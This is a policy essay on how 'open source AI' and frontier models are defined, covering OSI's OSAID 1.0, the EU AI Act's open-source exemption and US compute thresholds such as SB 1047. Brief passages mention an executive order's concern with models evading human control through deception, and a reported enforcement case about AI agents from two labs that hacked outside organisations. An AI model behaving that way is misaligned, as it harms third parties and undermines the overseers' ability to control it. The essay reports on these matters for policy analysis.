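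According to ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say*, the first release candidate was supposed to be nearly final, with only bugs left to fix. The Open Source Initiative nevertheless tightened the text again in the second candidate, changing a "detailed" description to a "complete" one, and kept that wording in version 1.0.

Karsten Wade, who had helped review the Grok model, proposed a stricter compromise that would allow only open and public data, but OSI turned it down. In the forum thread *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, a supporter of the proposal argued that nobody can exercise a freedom over data they cannot see or afford. This supporter worried most about paid data, saying that its owners make their living by enforcing their rights and would pursue anyone who relied on OSI's definition.

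OSI kept all four classes, mainly for legal reasons. The law often lets a developer train on data but not share it, as EU copyright law does for text and data mining. Patients may agree to have their records used to build a medical system but not to have them published. What counts as public domain varies by country, so a company in one country may be unable to promise users elsewhere that the data are free to use. Large datasets also include copyrighted material by accident, and OSI did not want a model to lose its open source status over one such discovery.

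### Pythia, BLOOM and Llama 2 under the test

Volunteers tested the draft definitions on 13 systems, mostly in May 2024. Most volunteers could not finish because they could not find the necessary documents online. OSI tried to give each system at least one outside reviewer, but LLM360, a group that publishes open models, certified its own system, and three of Pythia's four reviewers worked for its developer, EleutherAI. OSI later described the results as a learning exercise, not a certification.

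Pythia passed. EleutherAI published the weights, training code and checkpoints under an open source licence, and identified the data. Those data face a legal challenge in the United States, which made Pythia important to the drafting. By its own account, OSI was testing whether a definition without a data requirement would include Pythia but exclude Llama, Grok and Microsoft's Phi-2. Checking a definition against clear cases is common and reasonable, but because OSI had decided which models belonged before it finished the test, the results cannot count as independent evidence that the definition is correct.

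BLOOM would pass if BigScience changed its RAIL licence, which fails because it lists forbidden uses. The reviewers found no missing component that would disqualify the model. StarCoder2, a model for writing code, and Falcon, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, were in the same position.

Llama 2 did not meet the definition because of both its licence and its missing components. Meta published neither the training code nor any useful account of the data, so Llama 2 would still not qualify if Meta removed the licence's limit of 700 million monthly users and its list of banned fields. Mistral's Mixtral is a clearer example, because its weights are licensed under Apache 2.0 and it failed because it lacked the other components.

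Besides Pythia, the models that passed were OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, Amber and CrystalCoder from LLM360, and T5 from Google. These are mostly research models.

### Whether the data are the source code

The security expert Bruce Schneier put the main objection bluntly in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024). He argued that training data are a neural network's source code, because they are how the model "gets programmed", so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. He suspected that industry had co-opted OSI. He accepted that medical data raise a real difficulty, and suggested calling models built on them "open weights".

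Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's executive director, replied in the comments under Schneier's post. He pointed out that Meta was fighting the definition, which is hard to reconcile with a capture by industry. He denied that the OSAID allowed secret data or mechanisms, saying that a developer must release the weights, all the code and "all the data that one can legally share". He was right about mechanisms, because version 1.0 requires the complete code, but his account of the data requirement matched the definition's intention better than its text. The problem with Schneier's alternative label is that it would give a system with published code and a full account of its data the same name as Llama.

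OSI's main argument for treating data differently from source code is based on how engineers work. Those who modify a trained model usually start from its weights, and the volunteer groups rated the training and data-processing code as more useful for modification than the data. But this argument also supports requiring less than the OSAID does, and some companies and developers who found the OSAID too strict made the same observation. Slides from January by Maffulli (2025), *What is Open Source AI and how to recognize one*, report their objection that developers had made thousands of derivatives of Llama without its training code. If the preferred form for modifying a model is whatever practitioners use, the weights alone might be enough.

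OSI argues that everyone should be able to fork a system, meaning take it in a new direction, with the same information as its original developers. That is a good reason to require the training code and also the training data, since the original developers had both. OSI stopped short of requiring all the data because of the law on sharing data and a fear of irrelevance. It argued that if every piece of training data had to be open, open source AI would shrink to a tiny niche. It prefers to let users choose between keeping what a model learned from unshareable data and retraining on the public part alone.

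The Free Software Foundation, which launched the free software movement in the 1980s, accepted the same medical example but drew the opposite conclusion. In a passage that Maffulli quoted on his slides, it allowed that a developer might have valid moral reasons to withhold personal medical data. It would still call the application as a whole nonfree, though using it "could be ethically excusable". This approach is simpler than OSI's because it recognises that a hospital's model can be worth having without the label. But withholding the label is a greater disadvantage where it carries legal benefits, as it does under the EU's AI Act, which has its own test.

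Open Future, a European think tank on digital openness, traced the disagreement to what people want from the standard. Model developers want to modify models, while advocates of open data want more data in public hands. To those advocates, a definition without a data requirement suggests that a model can be open while its data stay closed. In *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), Open Future defended OSI's choice as the pragmatic one but would have preferred tiers, or a different name for systems without open data. It also regretted that OSI did not at least mention sharing the data as one way to comply.

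OSI has since published an example that supports its critics. In OSI's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James describes an experiment in which researchers injected new facts into OLMo's training data and watched the model memorise and forget them. She offers it as proof of what open source AI makes possible, but the researchers used OLMo's full training data set, which the OSAID does not require developers to release.

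### Whether OSI moved too soon

Kühn objected to the timing of the OSAID as much as its content. He thought it should require developers to disclose enough for the public to reproduce a system, but he admitted he did not know whether only fully public, freely licensed data would be acceptable, and he guessed that the best minds would need at least a decade to find out. The software definition followed many years of practice with free programs. In 2024 there were only a few large language models to study, and a definition based on them would tend to accept whatever the first companies had done. He wanted OSI to reissue the text as "recommendations".

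He also predicted that OSI could loosen the OSAID later but would struggle to tighten it, because it could hardly tell organisations relying on the definition that the systems they call open source no longer qualify. Kühn announced that he would stand for OSI's board on the single issue of repeal, but noted that its by-laws let the sitting board reject the result of an election.

He blamed the weakness of the data clause on OSI's insistence that at least one existing system must pass. That can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo comes with its data and would have passed a stricter clause. The condition only ruled out requirements that no existing system could meet. OSI made the clause weaker than the condition required because it also wanted to include models like Pythia and a future medical AI.

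Peter Zaitsev, who founded the database company Percona, questioned the definition's format. He told ITPro that OSI had a "one size fits all" approach and should define a spectrum. OSI has kept its yes-or-no test. Maffulli compares it to software, where Linux and BSD have very different licences but both count as open source. Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, doubted that OSI should be involved in AI at all. She said its purpose was software, and she thought the new definition was splitting the people who had supported the old one.

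Meta disagreed with the definition. In heise online's *AI definition*, Meta's spokesperson said there was "no single valid definition of open source AI". Maffulli complained that critics who want more data were helping Meta make that case. That may be true, but the disagreement over data existed before it was useful to Meta.

### Whose approval counts

Kyle Mitchell, the lawyer who had examined OSI's trademarks, found a different problem in version 1.0. It requires the data information and parameters to be under "OSI-approved terms" and the code to be under "OSI-approved licenses". Mitchell's *Open Source When We Say So* points out that the software definition never mentions OSI. A program under a new licence that met the ten criteria was open source even if OSI had not yet reviewed the licence, or had declined to approve it, as it sometimes did with licences it considered redundant. Under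 the OSAID, if a developer published everything under new terms that let anyone do anything, the system would not qualify until OSI approved those terms.

OSI says it wrote "terms" because nobody yet knows whether weights need a licence, and it promises to approve only terms that protect the four freedoms. This is reassuring about how OSI will use its power of approval, but it doesn't answer Mitchell's question of why OSI has that power. He allowed that the drafters might have written the phrase without thinking. If so, they could remove it with a small edit, but they have not done so.

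He also doubted that OSI could get anyone to follow its definition. Companies had kept using "open" through two years of drafting and public criticism, and he thought OSI had little leverage over them while new technology and new money were at stake. Competitive advantage might change that if a model that OSI accepts ever came close to the commercial leaders.

### After the release

The endorsers at launch included EleutherAI, Mozilla, the software companies SUSE and Nextcloud, Bloomberg, and a digital agency of the French government. Well-known researchers such as Percy Liang and Arvind Narayanan signed as individuals. The launch list did not include any of the companies then selling leading models, or the Allen Institute, whose OLMo model had passed. OSI's board held a public question session the day after the release and spent much of it answering concerns about the new text, according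 to Brockmeier (2024), *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*.

OSI refuses to certify individual AI systems. It will review legal documents, as it does for software, and leave others to judge particular models. The launch announcement had promised open, community-led evaluations, but volunteers' failure to find documents in 2024 had persuaded OSI that only a system's makers could supply the necessary list of parts. Reviewing legal documents works better for software, because thousands of programs share a handful of licences and approving one licence settles most of the question for every program that uses it. Each model has its own training data, so somebody has to read its data information to check that it is complete. Open Future had said at the outset that compliance would ultimately have to concern the systems themselves. Without a review of each system, a company that labels its model open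 source risks criticism but no adverse ruling.

Ten months after the release, OSI reported that some developers, including IBM with its Granite models, were publishing more of their training code, but that many people still said "open source AI" when they meant open weights. OSI's own short descriptions have also become slightly less precise. In 2025 it told an audience that developers must provide the complete training data, or detailed information where "distribution isn't possible". In an article of September 2026, Steen-James omitted that condition, writing that developers must release the data or a detailed account of them.

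A revision is overdue by OSI's own timetable. Maffulli's slides proposed collecting problems in 2025 and fixing the major ones by the last quarter of 2026. In October 2025 OSI was discussing recommendations to its board for an updated version, according to the programme entry for All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025). OSI then gained a new executive director, Duane O'Brien, and a two-year fellowship at Duke University. The fellow is Gabriel Toscano, who had surveyed the licences on Hugging Face, and Red Hat, Amazon Web Services, Google, Automattic and Mozilla sponsored the fellowship's launch. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Fellowship Announced at UN Open Source Week* presents revising the OSAID as a possibility to explore in workshops, within a programme meant to be broader than the definition.

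In August 2026, Mark Surman, whose foundation had endorsed version 1.0, presented a separate framework for openness in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*. He treated what meaningful openness requires, and who gets a say in it, as questions still under discussion. Mozilla did not quite withdraw its endorsement, but publishing its own framework within two years is a poor sign for a text meant to settle the meaning of a term.

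On 1 December 2026, version 1.0 of the definition was still current on the Open Source Initiative's (OSI's) website. By then OSI had begun a series of small meetings about the definition's future, scheduled for Raleigh on 21 October and Barcelona on 27 October. According to OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), the meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but may not reveal who said it. That should help companies that could not speak officially in 2024, when volunteers voted under their own initials. It will also make it harder for outsiders to learn who asked for any change to the next version.

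## How the EU wrote "open source" into the AI Act (2023–2026)

In 2023, partners of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) warned that EU regulators might define open source AI without them, and the EU more or less did. It adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024, over four months before OSI released version 1.0 of its definition. The Act excuses providers of open source models from several duties. But it never defines "open source", according to the law firm Orrick's guide *The EU AI Act* (2024), and this left the European Commission, the EU's executive, some room to interpret the phrase. The Commission published its interpretation in July 2025, three months after releasing a stricter version for comment.

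### What the exemption removes

The exemption concerns general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do a wide range of distinct tasks. A company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market is its "provider". Uploading a model to a public website counts as putting it on the market, according to the European Commission's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. The Act covers free downloads as well as paid ones, so open models need an exemption to escape any duties.

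Section 4 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists the three duties that an open source provider can drop:

- drawing up technical documentation, which covers how the provider trained and tested the model and how the model performed, and giving it to the authorities on request;
- giving documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems;
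- appointing a representative in the EU, if the provider comes from outside it.

Article 53(2) of the Act removes both documentation duties, and Article 54(6) removes the duty to appoint a representative.

All providers still have two duties. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. They must also publish a summary of the content used for training. The summary must be "sufficiently detailed", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 53*, and follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

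The Commission takes its reasons for the exemption from recital 102, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the Act. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them as evidence of what the lawmakers meant. The reasons are that open models can help research and economic growth, and that a provider that publishes the weights, with information on the model's architecture and use, is assumed to ensure "high levels of transparency and openness" already. The Commission concedes that an open licence may reveal little about the training data or copyright compliance, so the duties on those two subjects still apply.

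The same objection applies to some of the duties that the exemption removes. Nobody can read a model's test results or training energy use from its weights, yet an exempt provider does not have to document either. A company that builds on a closed model is entitled to documentation on the origin and selection of the model's training data, while one that builds on an exempt model may have only the public summary.

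The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, a class that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Recital 104 states that transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to excuse the provider of such a model from its obligations. That makes sense for duties such as assessing risks and securing the model against theft, because publishing the weights does nothing to fulfil them. But the two documentation duties also apply again, although the weights of a large open model are just as public as those of a small one. The lawmakers evidently did not think that published weights give the authorities enough information about a model that could do serious harm.

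The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The open-source exemption therefore matters mainly between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is inside that range. The April draft had set the lower limit at 10^22. The Commission raised it because its examples below 10^23 were research models from non-commercial groups, which it did not consider representative of what the Act should cover. Raising the limit probably helped academic developers more than the exemption does, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models normally don't apply to a model below the limit, so nobody needs to examine its licence.

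### The four rights in the licence

Article 53(2) requires a "free and open-source licence" that allows access, use, modification and distribution. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats these as four separate rights, and a licence that lacks any one of them does not qualify.

- **Access:** anyone interested can obtain the model without paying or meeting other restrictions. The provider may verify users as a safety or security measure, provided it does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.
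- **Use:** the provider will not use its intellectual property rights to restrict what people do with the model, or to charge them for using it.
- **Modification:** anyone may alter the model without payment or other restrictions.
- **Distribution:** anyone may pass the model on, under limited conditions such as crediting the author and keeping the copyright notice.

A licence may include copyleft terms, but one without them must let recipients release their own versions on any terms, including proprietary ones.

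The EU's list of rights resembles the four freedoms of free software, but it replaces the right to study with a right of access. Without a right to study, there is less reason to require training code or data, and the EU test requires neither.

The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence: limiting use to non-commercial or research purposes, banning distribution of the model or its components, restricting use once a product has a certain number of users, and requiring a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

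Paragraph 84 of the guidelines lets a licence include safety terms that OSI does not allow. The licence must still "generally permit use for any purpose", but it may reasonably restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The restrictions must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. This seems to conflict with paragraph 80, under which a licence should contain no restrictions on use except those that secure attribution and copyleft. The Commission presumably meant paragraph 84 as an exception, but paragraph 80 does not mention one.

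### Payment and published information

Under Recital 103, a provider also loses the exemption for a model that it sells or otherwise monetises. According to the European Commission, a provider monetises a model if academics use it for free while companies, or users above a certain scale, have to pay. The same applies if people must buy support, training or maintenance to get access, or pay for a service without which the model would not work. Hosting the model only on the provider's own website counts too, if visitors must pay or see paid advertisements.

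Demanding personal data counts as monetisation, unless the provider processes the data only for the model's security and makes no money from them. Transactions between microenterprises, the EU's smallest class of firm, do not count as monetisation.

The Commission still lets providers sell optional extras, as long as the free model remains usable and nobody has to buy anything. These extras can include paid support, update systems, plug-ins and even "premium versions of the model with advanced features", so a company can give away one model and sell a better one.

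Finally, the provider must publish the weights and other parameters, along with information on the model's architecture and use. The usage information must cover at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means for building it into a product, such as instructions and tools. Much of this overlaps with the documentation that closed providers must give to companies that build on their models, but an exempt provider's documentation is public and can leave out the training data.

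### What changed between April and July 2025

The Commission took comments on its draft from 22 April to 22 May 2025 and showed member states a revised text on 30 June. The final guidelines, dated 18 July, differ from the draft on several points.

| Question | April draft | July guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| May a licence restrict dangerous uses? | No. Conditions may only secure credit and comparable terms of distribution | Yes, if the terms are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory |
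| May the provider verify users? | Not mentioned; access must be free of restrictions | Yes, without unfair discrimination |
| Does paid support count as monetisation? | Yes, except between microenterprises | Only if users must buy it or the model would not work without it |
| When do personal data count as monetisation? | When the provider uses data collected through the model or related services, unless solely for security, compatibility or interoperability | When people must supply data to get or use the model, unless solely for security and without commercial gain |
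| Which licence terms disqualify a model? | No examples | Four examples, including user thresholds |
| What must the usage information contain? | Documentation clear enough to let people use, modify and distribute the model | The same, with a minimum list of contents |

The change on dangerous uses moved the test further from the software tradition. The April draft had come close to criterion 6 of the Open Source Definition, which bars restrictions on fields of use, because it let providers require only credit and copyleft.

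The Commission's July guidelines are more lenient on paid support than its April draft, which had based a stricter rule on recital 103. The July version makes better commercial sense and is closer to software practice, where companies have long given programs away and sold help with them. But the guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, so a company that relies on the July text takes a small risk that the judges will find it too generous and prefer the draft's view.

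Providers' position also weakened slightly. They can no longer justify demanding personal data to improve compatibility, and a company whose licence sets a user threshold can no longer argue that the Commission has left open whether the licence counts as open source.

The European Commission credits feedback from model providers, civil society, academics, member states and others, but does not say who asked for which change. The changes gave developers who use responsible-use licences a chance of qualifying, and gave companies that give away weights and sell services around them much more certainty.

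### The EU test beside the OSAID

Both the EU test and the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) require that people be able to download the weights, change them and pass them on. They differ on most other points.

| | EU exemption | OSAID 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What a pass brings | Relief from three legal duties | The name "open source AI" |
| Rights | Access, use, modify, distribute | Use, study, modify, share |
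| Training data | Not required; every provider publishes a summary anyway | A complete description of all the data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system |
| Training code | Not required | Complete code required |
| Limits on use | Proportionate safety terms allowed | None allowed |
| Payment | No charge for the model, and limits on related business | No rule on how the developer earns money |
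| Most advanced models | No exemption if the model has systemic risk | Can qualify |
| Who decides | The Commission, and ultimately the Court of Justice | OSI approves legal terms; others judge each model |

Volunteers checked several models for OSI in 2024, and some of those models could get a different result under the EU's test. Pythia should pass both tests, and Llama 2 fails both. Mixtral failed OSI's test, but its Apache 2.0 licence gives all the rights the EU asks for, so it could be exempt if its developer, Mistral, also published the required usage information. BLOOM failed OSI's test only because of the use restrictions in its licence, which the EU might accept.

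The EU test also depends more heavily on copyright. The Commission describes free and open source licensing as a way of using copyright to spread a model widely. OSI left open whether copyright covers weights. If a court found that it does not, anyone could use a published model without a licence, and it would be unclear how to apply the EU's licence condition.

In *Open source and AI*, the consultancy inno³ correctly describes the Act's definition as minimalist, since it guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical chance of reproducing the model. It also argues that the definition allows open-washing of models such as Llama, whose licences restrict use. The July guidelines largely prevent this for the exemption, because they name user thresholds as disqualifying. But they apply only to the AI Act and do not regulate advertising, so a company that fails the Commission's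 test can write the documentation it owes and still call its model open source.

### Four licences and business models under the test

A Llama-type licence with a user cap does not qualify for the open-source exemption. Meta's threshold of 700 million monthly users affects only a handful of companies, but the exemption depends on the licence as a whole, so Meta loses it entirely. The Llama 2 licence also bans using the model to improve other language models. That would be a second reason to refuse the exemption, since the ban protects Meta from competitors and has no evident safety purpose. Meta may still publish its weights, but it has to complete the required documentation. According to the European Commission, it has until 2 August 2027 to do so for models already on the market before 2 August 2025.

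Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, describes Meta's decision to release Muse Spark Open but not Muse Wonder as the split that the Act's exemption "is built around". The exemption does broadly follow that split, but Muse Spark Open may not qualify for it. Meta says that the licence's commercial terms let "many developers" use the model for free, so presumably some others have to pay, and the Commission treats free use for some and payment for others as monetisation. Muse Glimmer, which is under Apache 2.0, has a much better claim to the exemption.

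There is little sign that the exemption drove Meta's choice. Constantin reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, cited safety and capabilities and said that "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models".

Under the April draft, a responsible-use licence like BLOOM's RAIL would have failed automatically because it restricts use. Under the July text, each restriction is assessed on whether it addresses a significant risk and goes no further than necessary. A ban aimed at serious harm could pass. The clause on machine-generated text looks less likely to pass because it also covers steganography research. RAIL's paragraph 7, on restricting misuse remotely, is hard to reconcile with the Commission's expectation that providers promise not to restrict use.

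The guidelines do not directly address RAIL's rule that licensees must pass the restrictions on. Paragraph 80 permits terms that keep later copies under the same conditions, which suggests that a licence may also require licensees to pass on an acceptable safety restriction. Otherwise, the first person to redistribute the model could delete the restriction. But paragraph 82 gives recipients the right to release their versions under different terms, and a strict reader could use it to argue the opposite. At most, RAIL now has a case for qualifying as open source, and removing one or two clauses would strengthen that case.

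A company that releases its weights for free and sells optional support qualifies for the exemption, provided the licence and the published information are in order. It may sell consulting, a help desk or a more capable version, but it would lose the exemption if customers had to buy a maintenance contract before they could download the weights. The rule on paid security fixes is less clear. The Commission objects to paid services linked to a model's security "and without which the model would not work or be accessible", but it lists paid update systems among the acceptable extras. Read literally, this lets a provider charge for security fixes as long as the unfixed model still runs, which is an odd result for a law concerned with safety.

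A model offered only on the provider's paid platform does not qualify as open source under the AI Act. Users pay for access and cannot download the parameters, so they cannot modify or distribute them. Making the platform free would not be enough, because the parameters would remain private, and advertisements on a free platform also count as monetisation. However, the Commission's example concerns models offered "exclusively" on such a platform. A provider that publishes its weights on a site such as Hugging Face can also run a paid service, since customers who don't want to pay can download the model and run it themselves. Recital 103 says that offering a model through an open repository is not monetisation.

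### No ruling so far

As of early December 2026, nobody had reported a decision by the Commission or a court on any provider's claim to the exemption. The Commission could enforce these rules only from 2 August 2026, including by fining companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the AI Omnibus, a recent amending law that postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, did not change that date.

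The Commission has started with cases that do not depend on what "open source" means. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the first test concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside organisations. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still reporting on the Commission's questions to the two companies about those incidents.

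A dispute over the exemption may also take a long time to surface, because the guidelines contain no procedure for claiming it. A provider that decides it meets the conditions does not write the documentation. OSI, by contrast, reviews licences in public. An open letter that Uuk summarises complains that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them. The exemption has the same weakness, although anyone can read a published licence and compare it with the Commission's examples.

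The AI Office may settle any doubts about a provider in private. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those prove insufficient. After such a discussion, a provider with a questionable licence could delete a clause or write the missing documents, and other developers with similar clauses would not learn what the office had objected to.

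## First US definitions of the most advanced models (2023–2024)

While the EU was deciding which models to exempt from duties, US officials and legislators were working out which models to regulate. President Joe Biden issued the first US definition of the most advanced models in an October 2023 order, which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. California's legislature passed a bill with another definition in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Both definitions used a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, which reappeared in the state laws of 2025.

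### Two definitions in one executive order

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) regulated what it called "dual-use foundation models". Dual-use is an older security term for technology that can serve both good and harmful ends, as nuclear physics does. Under section 3(k) of the order, a model belongs to this class if it meets all of these conditions:

- its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which the model learns from the data without human labels;
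- it has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- it is useful in a wide range of contexts;
- it performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health and safety.

The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses.

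The order's definition addresses the danger directly. It covers a model whose refusals a user could remove with a little further training, which matters especially for open weights. But nobody can apply it with much certainty. The order sets no threshold for a "high" level of performance or an "easily" made modification, and a developer can't test a model it has not yet trained. The parameter count also excludes small models, even dangerous ones.

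That vagueness was a problem because the duties began before training. Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report their training plans, their protection of the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It therefore also required the Secretary to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, companies had to report any model that used more than 10^26 operations in training, or more than 10^23 if its training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

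A company could calculate before training began whether a model would reach the placeholder threshold of 10^26 operations, but the threshold could not separate dangerous models from harmless ones. It also covered no leading model of the time, since *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* puts the most capable models of 2024 at 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. This was partly deliberate, the paper explains, because a model trained with 10^26 operations would be a significant step beyond anything regulators had seen.

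Each definition covered some models that the other left out. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that was expert at breaking into computers would have met the descriptive definition, but its developer would not have had to report it. A small model trained only on protein sequences would not have met the descriptive definition, because it had too few parameters and its training data was too narrow, but its developer would have had to report it if training used more than 10^23 operations.

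Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society, in a collection on AI definitions by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, reports that Commerce kept both figures when it proposed its own reporting rules. He found that companies generally considered the definition manageable because they were already running such tests, but worried about how much sensitive information they would have to disclose. Labour and civil rights groups objected that the order's most concrete category of model dealt only with national security. Trump's revocation of the order on 20 January 2025 ended the dispute without any change to the definition's wording. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order without a vote in Congress.

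### The case for counting operations

Compute became the usual test because the alternatives are hard to use. Developers can measure it, outsiders can verify it, and capability tends to rise with it. *Legal Considerations* describes compute as a better proxy than parameter count or training data size because it tracks performance more closely and is difficult to manipulate.

A law could refer to capabilities instead, but regulators would have to rely on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and good benchmarks for general-purpose models are difficult to design. Developers also get the results only after training, so regulators could use a capability test to control a model's release but hardly its development. A law could also refer to risk itself, but that is even harder to measure.

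Lawmakers could also regulate models because they are unfamiliar. The US Toxic Substances Control Act does this for chemicals, treating any substance missing from an official list as new. Advanced models would then no longer be regulated in this way once regulators understood them. But someone would have to decide which models counted as understood, probably using another proxy.

The main objection is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a rule can still apply as written but gradually stop serving its purpose. Better training methods produce equally capable models with fewer operations, and these models fall below the threshold. *Legal Considerations* also cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people start to target it. Anna Lenhart, in the same collection as Singh, warns that developers may optimise their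 models to stay under the threshold.

Training compute also leaves out some sources of capability. Miranda Bogen, another contributor to Lenhart and colleagues, lists the computing a model does while reasoning through a user's request, small models made by distillation, and groups of small models working together.

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with very little compute. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), compared two figures for OpenAI's models. According to leaked specifications, GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. For a model of a given size, compute is proportional to tokens, so a noticeable change in behaviour could take about one 65-millionth of the original compute,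 which is too little for any practical compute threshold to capture.

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that the number will become outdated and suggest ways to manage this. One is to add a capability test for efficient models, though this gives up some of the certainty that made compute attractive. Another is to let a regulator update the number, which works as long as compute remains the right thing to measure. *Legal Considerations* warns that if a breakthrough made some other factor more important, an agency with power to change only the number might not be allowed to switch to that factor.

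Stan Adams of the Wikimedia Foundation, also in the collection, offers a more modest defence. He doubts that any definition can anticipate every risk, and asks whether regulators should address most of the foreseeable risks rather than spend far more pursuing the rest. He also suggests that a compute threshold may be meant to identify companies rich enough to bear the burden. Because compute costs money, a threshold probably identifies those companies better than it measures danger.

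### SB 1047 and the equally capable model

California's Senate Bill 1047 initially used the capability test to define the models it covered. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, with the advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as sponsors. It required developers of "covered models" to adopt safety protocols before training and restricted the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

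The state Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. At that point a model was covered if it met either of two tests:

1. its training used more than 10^26 operations; or
2. its training used enough compute that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to that of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, as judged by common benchmarks.

The second test compared models with those of a fixed year, 2024. As training methods improved, developers would need less compute to match a 2024 model, and the definition would cover their models without amendment. An earlier draft also had the words "in 2024" in the test based on compute alone. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), they were left over from previous drafting, and Wiener agreed to delete them.

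The second test still depended partly on compute, because it was based on the performance people should expect from a given amount of compute, not simply on how well the model performed. A distilled model that matched the 2024 standard with very little training could have caused an argument, since its developer might say that nobody would expect that performance from so few operations.

The Senate's bill defined the models it covered by a fixed standard, which would eventually have included quite ordinary ones. But a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" from most of the bill's duties by certifying that its model was no more capable than another that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities.

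### From "or" to "and"

On 5 June 2024, Wiener replaced the capability test in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024) with a test based on cost. The Assembly changed the bill further over the summer.

| | Senate text, May | Amended text, 5 June | Final text, passed in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
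| Second test | **Or** similar expected performance | **And** compute worth over $100 million | **And** compute worth over $100 million |
| Fine-tuned copy of a covered model | Always a derivative of the original | Stops being a derivative above 25% of the original compute | A new covered model from 3 × 10^25 operations, if that compute is worth over $10 million |
| Who could change the compute figure | The legislature | The legislature | A state agency, from 2027 |

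The final text counted the cost of compute but not salaries or data. It valued the compute at average market prices for cloud computing when training started, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", so a company that owned its chips could not avoid the definition by showing that it paid less than the market rate.

Two examples show how much the small word mattered.

Suppose a developer uses an efficient new method to train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and the model could reasonably be expected to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. The May text covers this model because it passes the second test, and passing either test is enough, even though it used only half the compute the first test requires. The final text makes the compute test compulsory, so the bill no longer covers the model, even if training cost $200 million.

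Now suppose that chips have become cheaper, and a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $60 million at market prices. The May text covers this model on compute alone. The final text does not, because the model has twice the necessary compute but its training cost is $40 million below the threshold.

The second example depends on the price of computing. In July 2024 the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) put the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at about $100 million, or $1 for every 10^18 operations. At that price the two conditions were nearly the same, so the new one changed little at first. After that, the real threshold would be

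the larger of 10^26 operations and ($100 million ÷ price per operation).

In the example, the price has fallen to 30 cents per 10^18 operations, which raises the real threshold to about 3.3 × 10^26. At 10 cents it would be 10^27. The final text also raised the dollar figure each year with inflation. According to *Legal Considerations*, the May text was meant to keep the law from covering too little as technology improved, and the final text was meant to keep it from covering too much.

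In its analysis of 18 June, the Assembly committee considered that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a catastrophe, and that models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. Its amendments therefore let a state body reset the compute threshold from 2027. They left the $100 million floor to the legislature, which the committee presented as a reassurance to small developers.

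The cost floor undercut the regulator's power to lower the compute threshold. At 2024 prices, a 10^25 model cost about $10 million to train, so if the regulator had lowered the threshold to 10^25, the cost floor would still have excluded nearly every model the change was meant to reach. Falling prices would have made lowering the threshold even less effective. In practice, the regulator could only have narrowed the law. The analysis noted that the legislature might have to act if 10^26 models became both cheap and dangerous, but it did not address the same problem in its own example of a 10^25 model.

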